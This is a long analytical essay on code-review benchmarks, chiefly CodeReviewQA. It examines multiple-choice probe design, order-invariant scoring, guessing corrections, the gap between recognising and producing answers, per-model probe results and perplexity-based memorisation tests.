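Code review benchmarks now rarely test the understanding and analysis of code changes as a separate task. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 14 datasets that did so from before the era of large language models, and only one since. Researchers now mostly include this step in tasks where the model generates a complete review. Khan and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks measure subtasks again, and designers who do this would have to decide where to divide the work.

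Each stage of the task should produce a result that evaluators can check and that a solver needs to finish it. Together, the stages should cover the whole task, since otherwise a model could pass every probe and still fail the task for a reason that no probe tests.

CodeReviewQA does well on the first requirement, because comparing the old and new code gives the correct type and lines without manual labelling. It does less well on the second, because an edit that differs from the developer's may have a different type or different lines. For example, a model that followed the reviewer's other suggestion, to read the Python versions from a configuration file, might need to change an import line as well as line 4. The probes therefore share some of the strictness of exact match.

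*Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026) gives some independent support for dividing an edit in this way. It describes TRACE, a tool that suggests the next edits in a project. One part of TRACE finds the lines to edit and the type of each edit, and another part writes the new code. TRACE has these stages because its designers built them in, but a language model may not have them. The evaluation of TRACE also tests the writing stage separately, which CodeReviewQA doesn't.

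Two other benchmarks divide programming work differently. FAUN-Eval, introduced in *A Real-World Benchmark for Evaluating Fine-Grained Issue Solving Capabilities* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), was an early attempt to split up the kind of bug-fixing task found in SWE-bench. *DependEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models understand how the files in a project depend on one another.

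| Benchmark | Task | What the model receives | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN-Eval | Question answering | A problem report | Overlap with the reply a person gave |
| FAUN-Eval | Localisation | A problem report and a list of the project's files | Exact match with the path of the file that the developers changed |
| FAUN-Eval | Code editing | The report, the developers' description of their fix, and the correct file | Similarity to the developers' code |
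| DependEval | Dependency recognition | A set of files | Match with the order in which the files depend on one another |
| DependEval | Repository construction | Descriptions of a project and its files | Overlap with the project's real dependencies |
| DependEval | Multi-file editing | Several files and a request for a new feature | Marks from a judge model |

FAUN-Eval shows how hard it can be to find a result that evaluators can check. In one of its questions, a user of a mathematics library reports that reversing a list of true and false values produces negative numbers. The reply explains that Python treats true and false as 1 and 0, so this is the expected behaviour. Four measures score a model's answer by how much its wording overlaps with the reply, so a model could give the same explanation in different words and score badly. The best model averaged only 0.18 out of 1, which is weak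 evidence of how often it was right.

File paths are easy to check, but scoring them by exact match also penalises models for formatting. GPT-4o named the right file for 65% of the problems, while CodeQwen-1.5-Chat and a 33-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder scored zero. Hu, Peng and colleagues found that the two models that scored zero had added explanations when the instructions asked only for a path. CodeQwen came third out of ten at code editing, so it had some relevant ability. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem if the evaluator takes the model's most probable option letter as its answer, as Lin and colleagues did.

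Besides the result of the earlier stages, the editing task in FAUN-Eval gives the model the developers' description of their fix, which often contains the solution. The task is therefore closer to carrying out a known solution than to finding one. But removing the body of the description lowered three models' similarity scores by only 6% on average, so that text may not have helped them much.

A more serious limitation of FAUN-Eval and DependEval is that evaluators can't check whether a model that misunderstood a particular problem also failed to fix it. FAUN-Eval uses one set of 300 problems for question answering and another 300 for localisation and editing, and DependEval uses separate samples for each of its three tasks. CodeReviewQA allows this check because it uses the same comments for the full edit and for its probes.

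Without shared items, researchers can only compare average scores across models. Du and colleagues conclude from such a comparison that models strong in dependency recognition excel at multi-file editing, but their results include large exceptions. The table shows averages over the eight programming languages they tested.

| Model | Dependency recognition | Multi-file editing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.7 | 41.5 |
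| Phi-4 | 45.7 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.3 | 47.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly worse than Phi-4 at recognising dependencies but scored more than twice as high on editing. Weak models tend to be weak at both tasks, but this could just reflect general ability. The two scores also aren't on the same scale, because a judge model marks the editing task.

### What the three probes leave out

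None of CodeReviewQA's probes requires the model to write code, which is the benchmark's largest gap. Lin and colleagues reason that a model able to write the correct revision should at least be able to recognise it among wrong ones. This makes recognition a plausible minimum requirement for writing the revision, but passing the probe doesn't show that the model can write it. In the example about paths, the options already contain `sorted`, `set` and `str`, which a model writing the edit would have to produce itself.

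Research on fixing bugs suggests a similar gap between finding the right place to edit and making the right change. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) observes that locating a bug correctly does not guarantee a correct patch, and recommends testing subtasks alongside end-to-end tests to help diagnose failures. *Loc2Repair* (2026) adds that the system best at finding faulty files doesn't necessarily lead to the best repairs.

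To test the writing step, an evaluator would give the model the correct change type and lines, ask it to write the new code, and run tests on the result. *EDIT-Bench* (2025) provides most of the material for this. It contains 540 problems based on real requests for code edits, many of them vague. According to *SAFEdit* (2026), which evaluates a system on these problems, each comes with a set of tests and may also include a highlighted region of code and the user's cursor position. An evaluator can include the highlight to show the model the approximate location, so that it only has to work out the change and write it. Tests would work less well for scoring edits that respond to comments about readability.

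The benchmark leaves other abilities untested because of how Lin and colleagues selected the comments. Every comment asks for a change, so a model never has to recognise when a reviewer is only thinking aloud. The model also never has to search a project for the relevant file, ask the reviewer what an unclear comment means, or update code elsewhere that depends on the lines it changed.

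## What does a correct multiple-choice answer show about a stage?

Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a faster and more objective alternative to marking essays. He later warned that tests built on them reduce learning to finding shortcuts, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) recount in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Multiple-choice probes are also faster and more objective to score than written answers, but a model can get them right by finding shortcuts.

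A program can score multiple-choice answers without matching text. A model that tends to use single quotation marks isn't penalized for them, because it picks a revision instead of writing one. Designers can also adjust the difficulty by replacing the distractors, without collecting new review comments. Lin and colleagues suggest using a stronger model to write new distractors once scores approach the maximum.

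These advantages all concern scoring. A correct answer doesn't show that the model can do the work of the stage, because there are several ways to pick the right letter without doing that work.

### Guessing, elimination and shortcuts

A model can always guess. Suppose it knows the answer to a share $p$ of the questions and guesses evenly among $N$ options on the rest. Its expected accuracy $A$, and the usual correction for guessing, are

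$$A = p + \frac{1-p}{N}, \qquad p = \frac{A - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}.$$

A score of 60% therefore corresponds to knowing 47% of the answers if there are four options, and 40% if there are three.

The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options, but partial knowledge is common. A model that can rule out two of four options will be right half the time on the questions it doesn't know. If it can rule out all three distractors, it will always be right, even if it can't tell whether the remaining option is correct. This can happen on the solution question in the Python example, since anyone who knows Python can reject all three distractors.

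The options can also give away the answer on their own. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They tested it on held-out questions from several popular benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy by chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

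MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, includes extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. These made blind guessing less successful but made the correct option easier to spot. Clues to the correct option are difficult to remove. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, and models that are given only the options do worse on it than on the original. After training, however, Qwen3-4B reached 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

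These figures show that the answer options contain clues, but Chandak and colleagues caution that a model may not use them when it is also given the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

CodeReviewQA could have the same weakness, since a language model wrote the distractors for its solution questions. In the question about folder paths, for example, only the correct option has a familiar name. The hard localisation question for the same comment has a subtler clue. Its options are lines 5, 6 and 8; lines 1, 5 and 6; lines 3, 5 and 6; and lines 3, 5 and 8. The distractors resemble the correct set, so the correct lines tend to recur. If you count how often each line appears across the four options and add up the counts for each option, the correct answer (5, 6 and 8) ties with 3, 5 and 6 for the highest total. Guessing between those two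 raises the chance of being right from a quarter to a half. One example doesn't show how often this works, but an evaluator could find out by running the probes with the code and comment removed.

Models also favour certain letters or positions. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which models favoured some positions and changing the order of the options changed the ranking of models. A model can also attach the wrong letter to the right answer. In one response the paper quotes, the model explains that most Venus figurines, a type of prehistoric statuette, have been found in Europe, which was option A, but then answers "B. Africa".

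### Requiring the right answer in every order

Lin and colleagues give credit for a question only if the model answers correctly under every ordering of the options, a rule meant to deal with guessing and letter preferences. Three options have $3! = 6$ orderings and four have $4! = 24$. For each ordering, the model gets one token to answer, and the benchmark takes the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. The share of questions that earn credit is the model's order-invariant accuracy.

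The rule makes it very unlikely that a model will earn credit by guessing at random. Lin and colleagues give the probability of guessing correctly on all $N!$ orderings of the options as $(1/N)^{N!}$, which is 1 in 729 for three options and about 1 in 280 trillion for four. A model that always picks A also gets no credit, because the correct option is A in only some of the orderings.

But the rule doesn't protect against shortcuts that depend on what the options say. A model that rejects `>=` because it makes no sense will reject it in all 24 orderings. The rule also doesn't protect against a model that has a favourite answer. As the previous section noted, always answering "modify" would score 80.1% on the change type probe, while the best of the 72 models scored 79.9%.

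Some of these models may be answering "modify" to most change-type questions by default. Falcon-11B scored 79.6% on change type but only 0.1% on the easy localisation questions. A strong default to "modify" would produce this pattern, but the overall scores can't confirm it. Separate scores for additions, deletions and modifications would show whether the model has this default.

Requiring a correct answer in every ordering of the options also makes the score very sensitive to occasional errors. If a model picks the right option with probability $r$ in each ordering, independently, it gets credit for a question with $N$ options with probability $r^{N!}$.

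| Accuracy in each ordering | Credit with three options (6 orderings) | Credit with four options (24 orderings) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 79% |
| 97% | 83% | 48% |
| 95% | 74% | 29% |
| 90% | 53% | 8% |

A model that is right 97% of the time on both change type and localisation would score 83% on change type and 48% on localisation. The two scores aren't on the same scale, so a lower localisation score doesn't by itself show that localisation is harder for models. Localisation and solution scores are easier to compare because both kinds of question have four options.

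A model's answers to the same question in different option orders are usually correlated, because an easy question stays easy when the options move. The penalty is therefore smaller than the table suggests, since the table treats the answers as independent, but published results show that it can still be large.

Lin and colleagues separately measure how much a model's answers agree across orderings, which they call the proportion of plurality agreement. For each question, they calculate the share of orderings in which the model picked its most frequent answer, whether or not that answer was correct, and then average these shares over all the questions. The table shows this measure beside the order-invariant accuracy for four sets of results.

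| Model | Probe | Agreement across orderings | Order-invariant accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Solution, easy | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Localisation, easy | 94.3% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Solution, easy | 89.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Localisation, easy | 68.1% | 13.8% |

The two columns together put limits on a model's ordinary accuracy, meaning the share of correct answers over all questions and orderings. It is at least the order-invariant accuracy and at most the agreement, because a model can't pick the correct option more often than the option it picks most often. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on easy localisation, ordinary accuracy could be anywhere from 13.8% to 68.1%. The lower figure would mean that the model usually can't find the lines, and the higher one that it usually can but often changes its answer when the options are reordered.

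The same row shows that the model's answers to different orderings of a question are far from independent. If each answer had independently had a 68.1% chance of being right, the model would have earned credit on about one question in 10,000. It earned credit on more than one in eight, so its consistent answers must be concentrated on certain questions.

Agreement can also show that a model is ignoring the options. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had an agreement of 25.0% on easy localisation, the lowest value possible with four options. A model gets this value only if it picks each option in exactly six of the 24 orderings, as it would by always answering with the same letter. Random picks would give roughly 35%, because one option would usually be picked more often than the others by chance. This model's localisation score was zero, but any model that always answers with the same letter would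 score zero, however well it understood the code.

Lin and colleagues meant to include only models whose agreement was well above $1/N$, but this model stayed in the results even though it barely exceeded that level on any probe. They could reduce the problem by also publishing each model's average accuracy over all orderings, which they have already run. With a correction for guessing, that average would also make the three-option and four-option probes easier to compare.

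### Answering in a single token

Taking the answer from one token makes scoring simple, but the model can't write out its reasoning first. This matters most for reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. Lin and colleagues tested several, and the table compares three of them with ordinary models of the same size and family.

| Model | Type | Full edit | Localisation, easy | Solution, easy |
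|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 45.0% | 70.9% | 92.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 32.9% | 66.7% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 32.9% | 74.4% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Reasoning | 28.7% | 55.0% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 26.2% | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 4.9% | 0.7% | 12.1% |

The reasoning models did worse on both probes. The one-token limit may explain part of this, but not all of it, because they also did worse on the full edit, which takes many tokens. They may have been less suited to these prompts, which asked for code or a letter with no explanation.

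Molfese and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning more directly by testing eight ordinary models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 5,700 exam-style questions. A separate model extracted the final answers. Average accuracy was 58.0% when the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format and 60.3% when it asked the models to reason first. Accuracy rose more in science and mathematics, from 43.6% to 47.2%, and did not rise in the humanities. Reasoning also made scoring harder, because the final answer was harder to find in longer and sometimes contradictory responses.

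When Lin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B, an ordinary model, to think step by step before giving its final answer, its score fell from 84.2% to 66.6% on the easy solution questions and from 74.7% to 65.8% on easy localisation. The every-ordering rule may be partly responsible, because the model had to write 24 lines of reasoning for each question and a mistake in any of them would lose the credit. So letting models reason might not raise their scores unless the scoring rule changed too.

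A mismatch between what the prompt requests and what the program scores can do far more damage. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026) studied this in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, using models that answer questions about images and text. They added "Let me think step by step" to the prompt but still read the answer from the next token, before the model could generate any reasoning. On 4,241 science questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 80.76% to 45.48%. When they shuffled the options in five ways, the model picked whichever option came first 93.54% of the time.

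The model could still answer when Li and colleagues let it write out its reasoning. Accuracy recovered to 75.24%, even though they counted 215 responses without a readable answer as wrong. The effect varied a lot between models and benchmarks, and on one benchmark the added sentence raised the score by almost six points.

CodeReviewQA avoids this mistake. Its prompts ask for only the letter and end with "Answer:", and Li and colleagues found that such endings work well when the program reads the next token. A model trained to begin every response with reasoning might still have a similar problem, because its next token would naturally start an explanation.

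### Recognising an answer and producing one

Even with perfect scoring, a multiple-choice question tests whether a model can recognise an answer, but most real tasks require the model to produce one. Three studies have measured the difference by asking models the same questions with and without answer options.

Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that also exists in a multiple-choice version. They used a rule-based program to check the model's written answers, and measured how well other scoring methods agreed with that program question by question. Their measure was Scott's $\pi$, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple choice scored only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but failed to write the right answer.

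They recommend answer matching, in which the model answers without seeing any options and a second model compares its answer with the reference. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached an agreement of 0.97.

Chandak and colleagues also showed the model one option at a time and asked whether it was correct, giving credit only if the model judged every option correctly. The model's accuracy was about 50% by this method, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the agreement on individual questions was only 0.43. The average was about right, but the method often passed and failed the wrong questions. This is a particular problem when evaluators use probes to explain failures on individual edits.

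When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models' scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model scored 60%. Rankings also changed on both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro; for example, GPT-4o mini moved up and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B moved down. The comparison covers only questions that have a single correct answer and make sense without options, which were fewer than half of the original questions.

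Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found a similar drop in commercial systems with web search. They asked six chatbots questions about one day's BBC reporting in six languages, with and without five answer options, which gave 850 pairs of answers. The chatbots got 86.9% right with the options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three judge models graded the answers. All three judges agreed on 805 of the 850 answers, so the drop probably doesn't come from erratic grading.

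Blind guessing explains only part of this difference. If the chatbots had known 71% of the answers and guessed at random on the rest, they would have scored about 77% on five-option questions. The other ten points must come from something else, such as eliminating options or recognising a detail that the chatbot couldn't find by itself. Suzgun and colleagues tried to prevent elimination by giving each question several kinds of wrong option, including figures close to the right one and statements credited to the wrong person.

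Unlike Chandak and colleagues, they found that the models' ranking stayed the same. They compared only six models of quite different strength, which makes changes in rank less likely. The drop still ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, so multiple choice made the weakest model look closer to the others than it was.

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that a model can lose the ability to produce an answer but still recognise it. They studied pruning, which removes some of a model's internal connections so that it needs less compute to run. They took questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly both with and without answer options, pruned the model, and asked them again in both formats. The table shows how often the pruned model could still pick the right answer from the options but no longer produced it without them.

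| Language | Still recognised but no longer produced |
|---|---|
| Bengali | 50% |
| Swahili | 39% |
| Arabic | 35% |
| Russian | 34% |
| English | 12% |

One question asked when the Azores were discovered. The original model answered "Around 1427". The pruned model answered "the 15th century" but still picked the exact answer from a list. "The 15th century" is vague rather than false, so strict grading may account for some of the measured loss.

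Other tests support the main finding, however. Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question. At least one was correct for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% after, although accuracy on the model's most likely answer fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. The pruned model could often still produce the right answer but ranked it first less often.

The study also tested whether options help merely by showing what an answer should look like. Accuracy was 46.9% with no options, 42.2% with only the three distractors, and 75.8% when the correct answer was added. Harder distractors, spelled similarly to the correct answer, made little difference to the gap between recognising and producing it. The study used damaged models and short factual answers, so its percentages don't carry over to ordinary models or to code. But it shows that a model can still recognise answers it can no longer produce,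 and an evaluator using only multiple choice wouldn't notice that failure.

These results suggest that evaluators should remove the options where they can. For localisation, a model could list the line numbers, and a program could compare them with the correct set. For change type, it could name the type. Evaluators would have to make sure that formatting mistakes didn't count as failures, as they did in FAUN-Eval. For the solution stage, Chandak and colleagues suggest running the code, because answer matching doesn't suit coding tasks.

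### Interpreting a pass and a fail

A pass on a CodeReviewQA probe shows that the model, given the correct results of any earlier stages, preferred the correct option to these particular distractors regardless of the order of the options. How much a pass shows about the stage depends on the distractors. In the Python example, passing the solution question is mostly evidence that the model knows what `=` does. It would be stronger evidence that the model understood the comment if one of the distractors had left out version 3.11.

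A wrong answer is ambiguous in a different way, because the format may have caused it. When Lin and colleagues put two worked examples before each question, Llama-3.1-70B's score on the easy solution questions fell from 84.2% to 57.3%, although the questions were the same. Its score on the change type questions rose from 68.4% to 76.9%. Both examples were modifications, the most common answer, so they may have only nudged the model towards that answer without teaching it to recognise change types.

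The pattern of answers across orderings can help separate these explanations. A model that picks lines 1, 5 and 6 in all 24 orderings has probably misjudged where the change belongs. A model that picks the correct lines in 23 of the 24 probably hasn't, but order-invariant accuracy gives both models zero.

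## What did the code-review probes find, and do they explain the failed edits?

Lin and colleagues gave the full editing task and the probes to 72 open models, which they considered the state of the art in March 2025. They ran every model on their own hardware to read its answer probabilities, which limited them to models of about 72 billion parameters. The table shows results for five models. Where a cell has two scores, the first is for easy distractors and the second for hard ones.

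| Model | Change type | Localisation | Solution | Exact match on the full edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.4% | 74.7%, 69.0% | 84.2%, 76.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.8% | 64.2%, 58.3% | 97.1%, 90.9% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.0% | 70.1%, 58.7% | 76.2%, 65.7% | 46.4% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 77.8% | 14.3%, 11.3% | 39.7%, 32.7% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 77.7% | 1.8%, 1.8% | 12.2%, 8.0% | 30.3% |

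Larger models tended to write more edits that matched the developer's, but the gains were small above about 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B matched 46.6% of the edits, 3.7 percentage points less than Llama-3.1-70B, which is five times its size.

Localisation depended much more on model size. Most models in the smallest class, around 3 billion parameters or fewer, scored between 0% and 3% on the easy questions, while several of the largest scored above 70%. Size doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because the CodeLlama models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters all scored below 2%, even though the 34-billion version matched 43.1% of the edits.

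Lin and colleagues consider probes useful because models with similar end-to-end scores can have very different probe scores. For example, Gemma-2-27B and CodeLlama-70B are about a point apart on the full edit but 56 points apart on easy localisation. CodeLlama may have a weakness that the end-to-end score doesn't show, or a model may be able to write these edits without the ability that the localisation probe tests.

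One pair of models shows the opposite pattern. Llama-3.3-70B is a later release of Llama-3.1-70B, and each of its probe scores is within 2.4 points of the older model's. But it matched only 32.9% of the edits, 17 points fewer than the older model. The drop was 33 points on Python and 30 on Go, but only 6 on C. If the newer model had become worse at understanding comments, its probe scores would probably have fallen too. It may have formatted its code differently or made unrequested changes, either of which would prevent an exact match.

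Researchers have since tested much newer models on code review, but with different measures. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports precision and recall for seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review and rewrite each other's solutions to programming-contest problems, then scored the results with hidden tests. Claude's review raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's drafts from 71.6% to 89.7%. Neither study splits the work into stages, so neither updates the probe results here, which come from models now several generations old.

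### Why the change-type scores are flat

Change-type scores barely rise with size. Llama-3.2-3B scored 78.8%, and Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than 20 times larger, scored 79.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that this lack of improvement fundamentally limits how well models can edit. Llama-3.1-70B fits this conclusion poorly, since it had the best exact-match score of all 72 models but a lower change-type score than most models a tenth of its size.

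A simpler explanation is that many models nearly always answer "modify", which would score 80.1%. The scores for individual languages support this explanation much more strongly than the overall scores do. Each language has 100 comments, so every score in the table is also the number of comments the model answered correctly.

| Model | C | C++ | C# | Go | Java | JavaScript | PHP | Python | Ruby |
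|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-7B | 73 | 80 | 75 | 81 | 83 | 80 | 86 | 74 | 87 |
| Falcon-11B | 72 | 80 | 74 | 81 | 83 | 80 | 85 | 74 | 87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73 | 80 | 73 | 80 | 82 | 79 | 85 | 72 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75 | 81 | 82 | 80 | 83 | 79 | 77 | 75 | 86 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59 | 71 | 75 | 68 | 71 | 74 | 67 | 63 | 68 |

The first three models come from different organisations, yet their scores in each language are within two points of one another. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the models were judging each comment separately. A model that always answered "modify" would score exactly the share of modifications in each language. It would get 721 comments right in total, and CodeGemma-7B got 719.

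Qwen2.5-72B has almost the same overall score as CodeGemma-7B but probably answered differently. It scored seven points higher on C# and nine points lower on PHP, so it must have correctly labelled some additions or deletions and mislabelled some modifications. Llama-3.1-70B may score lower because it relies even less on the common answer. Its score therefore isn't good evidence that it is worse at distinguishing change types than a 3-billion-parameter model.

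### Failed edits compared with successful ones

To find out why edits fail, Lin and colleagues took the best model in each of five size classes and checked which probes it missed on the comments where its edit didn't match. The models missed at least one probe on 75.5% to 99.8% of these comments. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models struggled to understand the review.

The figures for failed edits mean little without the same figures for successful ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B missed at least one probe on 99.8% of its failed edits but also on 99.6% of its successful ones, so a missed probe barely helps predict whether this model's edit was right. These percentages imply that it passed every probe on only two of the 900 comments, one with a successful edit and one with a failed edit.

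The model's pass rate is low partly because the standard for passing is strict. Lin and colleagues count a localisation or solution probe as missed if the model fails either the easy or the hard version. With every ordering of the options included, a model must get all 102 answers right to pass every probe for a comment that asks for a modification.

The probes are more informative for Llama-3.1-70B, which missed at least one on 76.5% of its failed edits and 49.0% of its successful ones. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the chance that an edit matches given a missed probe:

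$$P(\text{match} \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{0.490 \times 0.503}{0.490 \times 0.503 + 0.765 \times 0.497} \approx 0.39.$$

The same calculation for comments where the model passed every probe gives 0.69. In numbers of comments, the results are roughly as follows.

| Llama-3.1-70B | Edit matched | Edit failed | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every probe | 231 | 105 | 69% |
| Missed at least one probe | 222 | 342 | 39% |

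This 29-point difference is far too large to be chance. But even if missed probes caused all of it, they would explain only about 37% of Llama's 447 failures, rather than 76.5%. If Llama's edits had matched 69% of the time on the 564 comments where it missed a probe, it would have had about 166 more matches.

Comparing failed and successful edits also changes which stages look important. Lin and colleagues report how often the models missed each probe on failed edits, and observe that change-type misses are seldom associated with failure while localisation misses often are. We can use their overall scores to calculate the change-type miss rates for successful edits, and a minimum rate for localisation.

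| Model | Change type missed, failed edits | Change type missed, successful edits | Localisation missed, failed edits | Localisation missed, successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 23.4% | 20% | 99.4% | At least 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.2% | 20% | 93.0% | At least 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 29.3% | 22% | 74.0% | At least 49% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 25.7% | 26% | 53.7% | At least 27% |
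| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.4% | 26% | 46.3% | At least 15% |

For the smaller models, localisation misses are common among failed edits mainly because they are common among successful ones too. Gemma-2-27B missed the change type equally often whether or not its edit matched, so those misses explain none of its failures. Of the five models, only Llama-3.1-70B was clearly more likely to miss the change type when its edit failed. For the two largest models, localisation could be anything from a strong predictor of failure to no predictor at all, depending on how far the true figure for successful edits is above the minimum.

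### How a model can miss a probe and still get the edit right

When a model edits the code correctly but gets the probes wrong, Lin and colleagues attribute its success to memorisation. Other researchers now repeat this explanation as a finding. Xiang and colleagues, for example, write that "apparent success on code refinement often reflects memorization rather than comprehension".

Memorisation doesn't fit the pattern across model sizes well. Larger models generally memorise more of their training data, which is why Lin and colleagues chose the largest ones they could run for their memorisation test. But the share of successful edits with a missed probe fell steadily as the models got larger. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B got 272 edits right despite missing a probe, and Llama-3.1-70B got 222. If these edits were memorised, the 3-billion-parameter model would have memorised more of them than the 70-billion-parameter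 one. The pattern doesn't rule out memorisation, because a large model could also pass the probes on edits it had memorised. But it does mean that you can't measure memorisation by counting successes with missed probes.

Many of the small models' misses were probably due to trouble with the question format. Lin and colleagues tested both the general version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and the Coder version, which is specialised for programming. In the table, agreement is the measure of consistency across orderings from the previous section.

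| Model | Exact match on the full edit | Localisation, easy | Agreement on easy localisation | Solution, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.3% | 39.3% | 82.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30.3% | 1.8% | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 31.8% | 81.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41.0% | 13.8% | 68.1% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.8% | 65.4% | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 46.6% | 46.7% | 82.4% | 65.5% |

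At all three sizes, the Coder version wrote more matching edits than the general model but did worse at localisation. The Coder models had seen more code, which might support the memorisation theory. But Qwen2.5-Coder-3B also changed its answer in about half of the orderings, while the general model of the same size was fairly consistent. This looks more like difficulty with multiple-choice questions than a consistent error about where the edit belongs, although a model that was guessing might also change its answers.

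Larger models are more consistent, so format trouble is less likely to explain most of their misses. But these models still get no credit for a probe if they slip on just one of its 24 orderings, and Lin and colleagues don't report how many of Llama's 222 successes with a missed probe involved only one or two slips.

For some comments, a model can also write the edit without going through the stages. In one of the benchmark's C++ examples, the code checks its inputs with `KOKKOS_ASSERT`. The reviewer says this is fine but that "there is also a `KOKKOS_EXPECTS`" for checking preconditions. The developer replaced the first name with the second on lines 5 and 13. A model can make the same edit by replacing the name wherever it appears as it copies out the code, without knowing any line numbers.

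A model may sometimes not need the reviewer's comment, because the code itself may contain enough clues to guess the change. The survey *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) compares earlier systems that revised code with and without the comment, and could not conclusively confirm that the comment improved results. Those systems were much weaker than current models, and their data was noisier. An evaluator could measure how often models succeed without the comment in CodeReviewQA by deleting the comments and running the editing task again. Edits that still matched would have come from memory or from clues in the code.

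### What perplexity can show about memorisation

Lin and colleagues did test for memorisation directly, using two measures of how well a model predicts a text. One is the five-token accuracy described earlier. The other is perplexity, which for a text of $t$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Unusually low perplexity can be a sign that a text was in the training data.

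CodeReviewQA reports both measures for its own benchmark and for two older ones, CodeReviewer (2022) and CodeReview-New (2024). Most of the comments in CodeReviewQA came from CodeReview-New. Each cell gives the perplexity followed by the five-token accuracy.

| Text | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer, editing format | 4.1, 28.1% | 3.6, 30.7% |
| CodeReview-New, editing format | 4.4, 40.3% | 3.9, 42.6% |
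| CodeReviewQA, editing format | 4.5, 40.3% | 4.1, 42.0% |
| CodeReviewQA, multiple-choice format | 6.0, 25.1% | 5.4, 26.8% |

Lin and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the multiple-choice format reduces the effects of memorisation. But the two formats are different texts, and a model's perplexity depends on how predictable a text is as well as on whether the model has seen it before. A shopping list has higher perplexity than a nursery rhyme even if neither was in the training data.

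The distractors also make the multiple-choice text harder to predict. Suppose half of its tokens are the original code and comment, and Llama predicts them as well as before, with a perplexity of 4.5. If the other half had a perplexity of 8, the whole text would have a perplexity of $\sqrt{4.5 \times 8} = 6.0$, the figure in the table. The increase could therefore happen without any change in how much the model remembers.

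The editing format is also easy to predict because it contains the old code, the comment and then the new code, most of which is usually copied from the old. A model can predict the copied lines from the old code a few lines earlier, even if it never saw the project in training. Some of the 40.3% accuracy must come from this copying.

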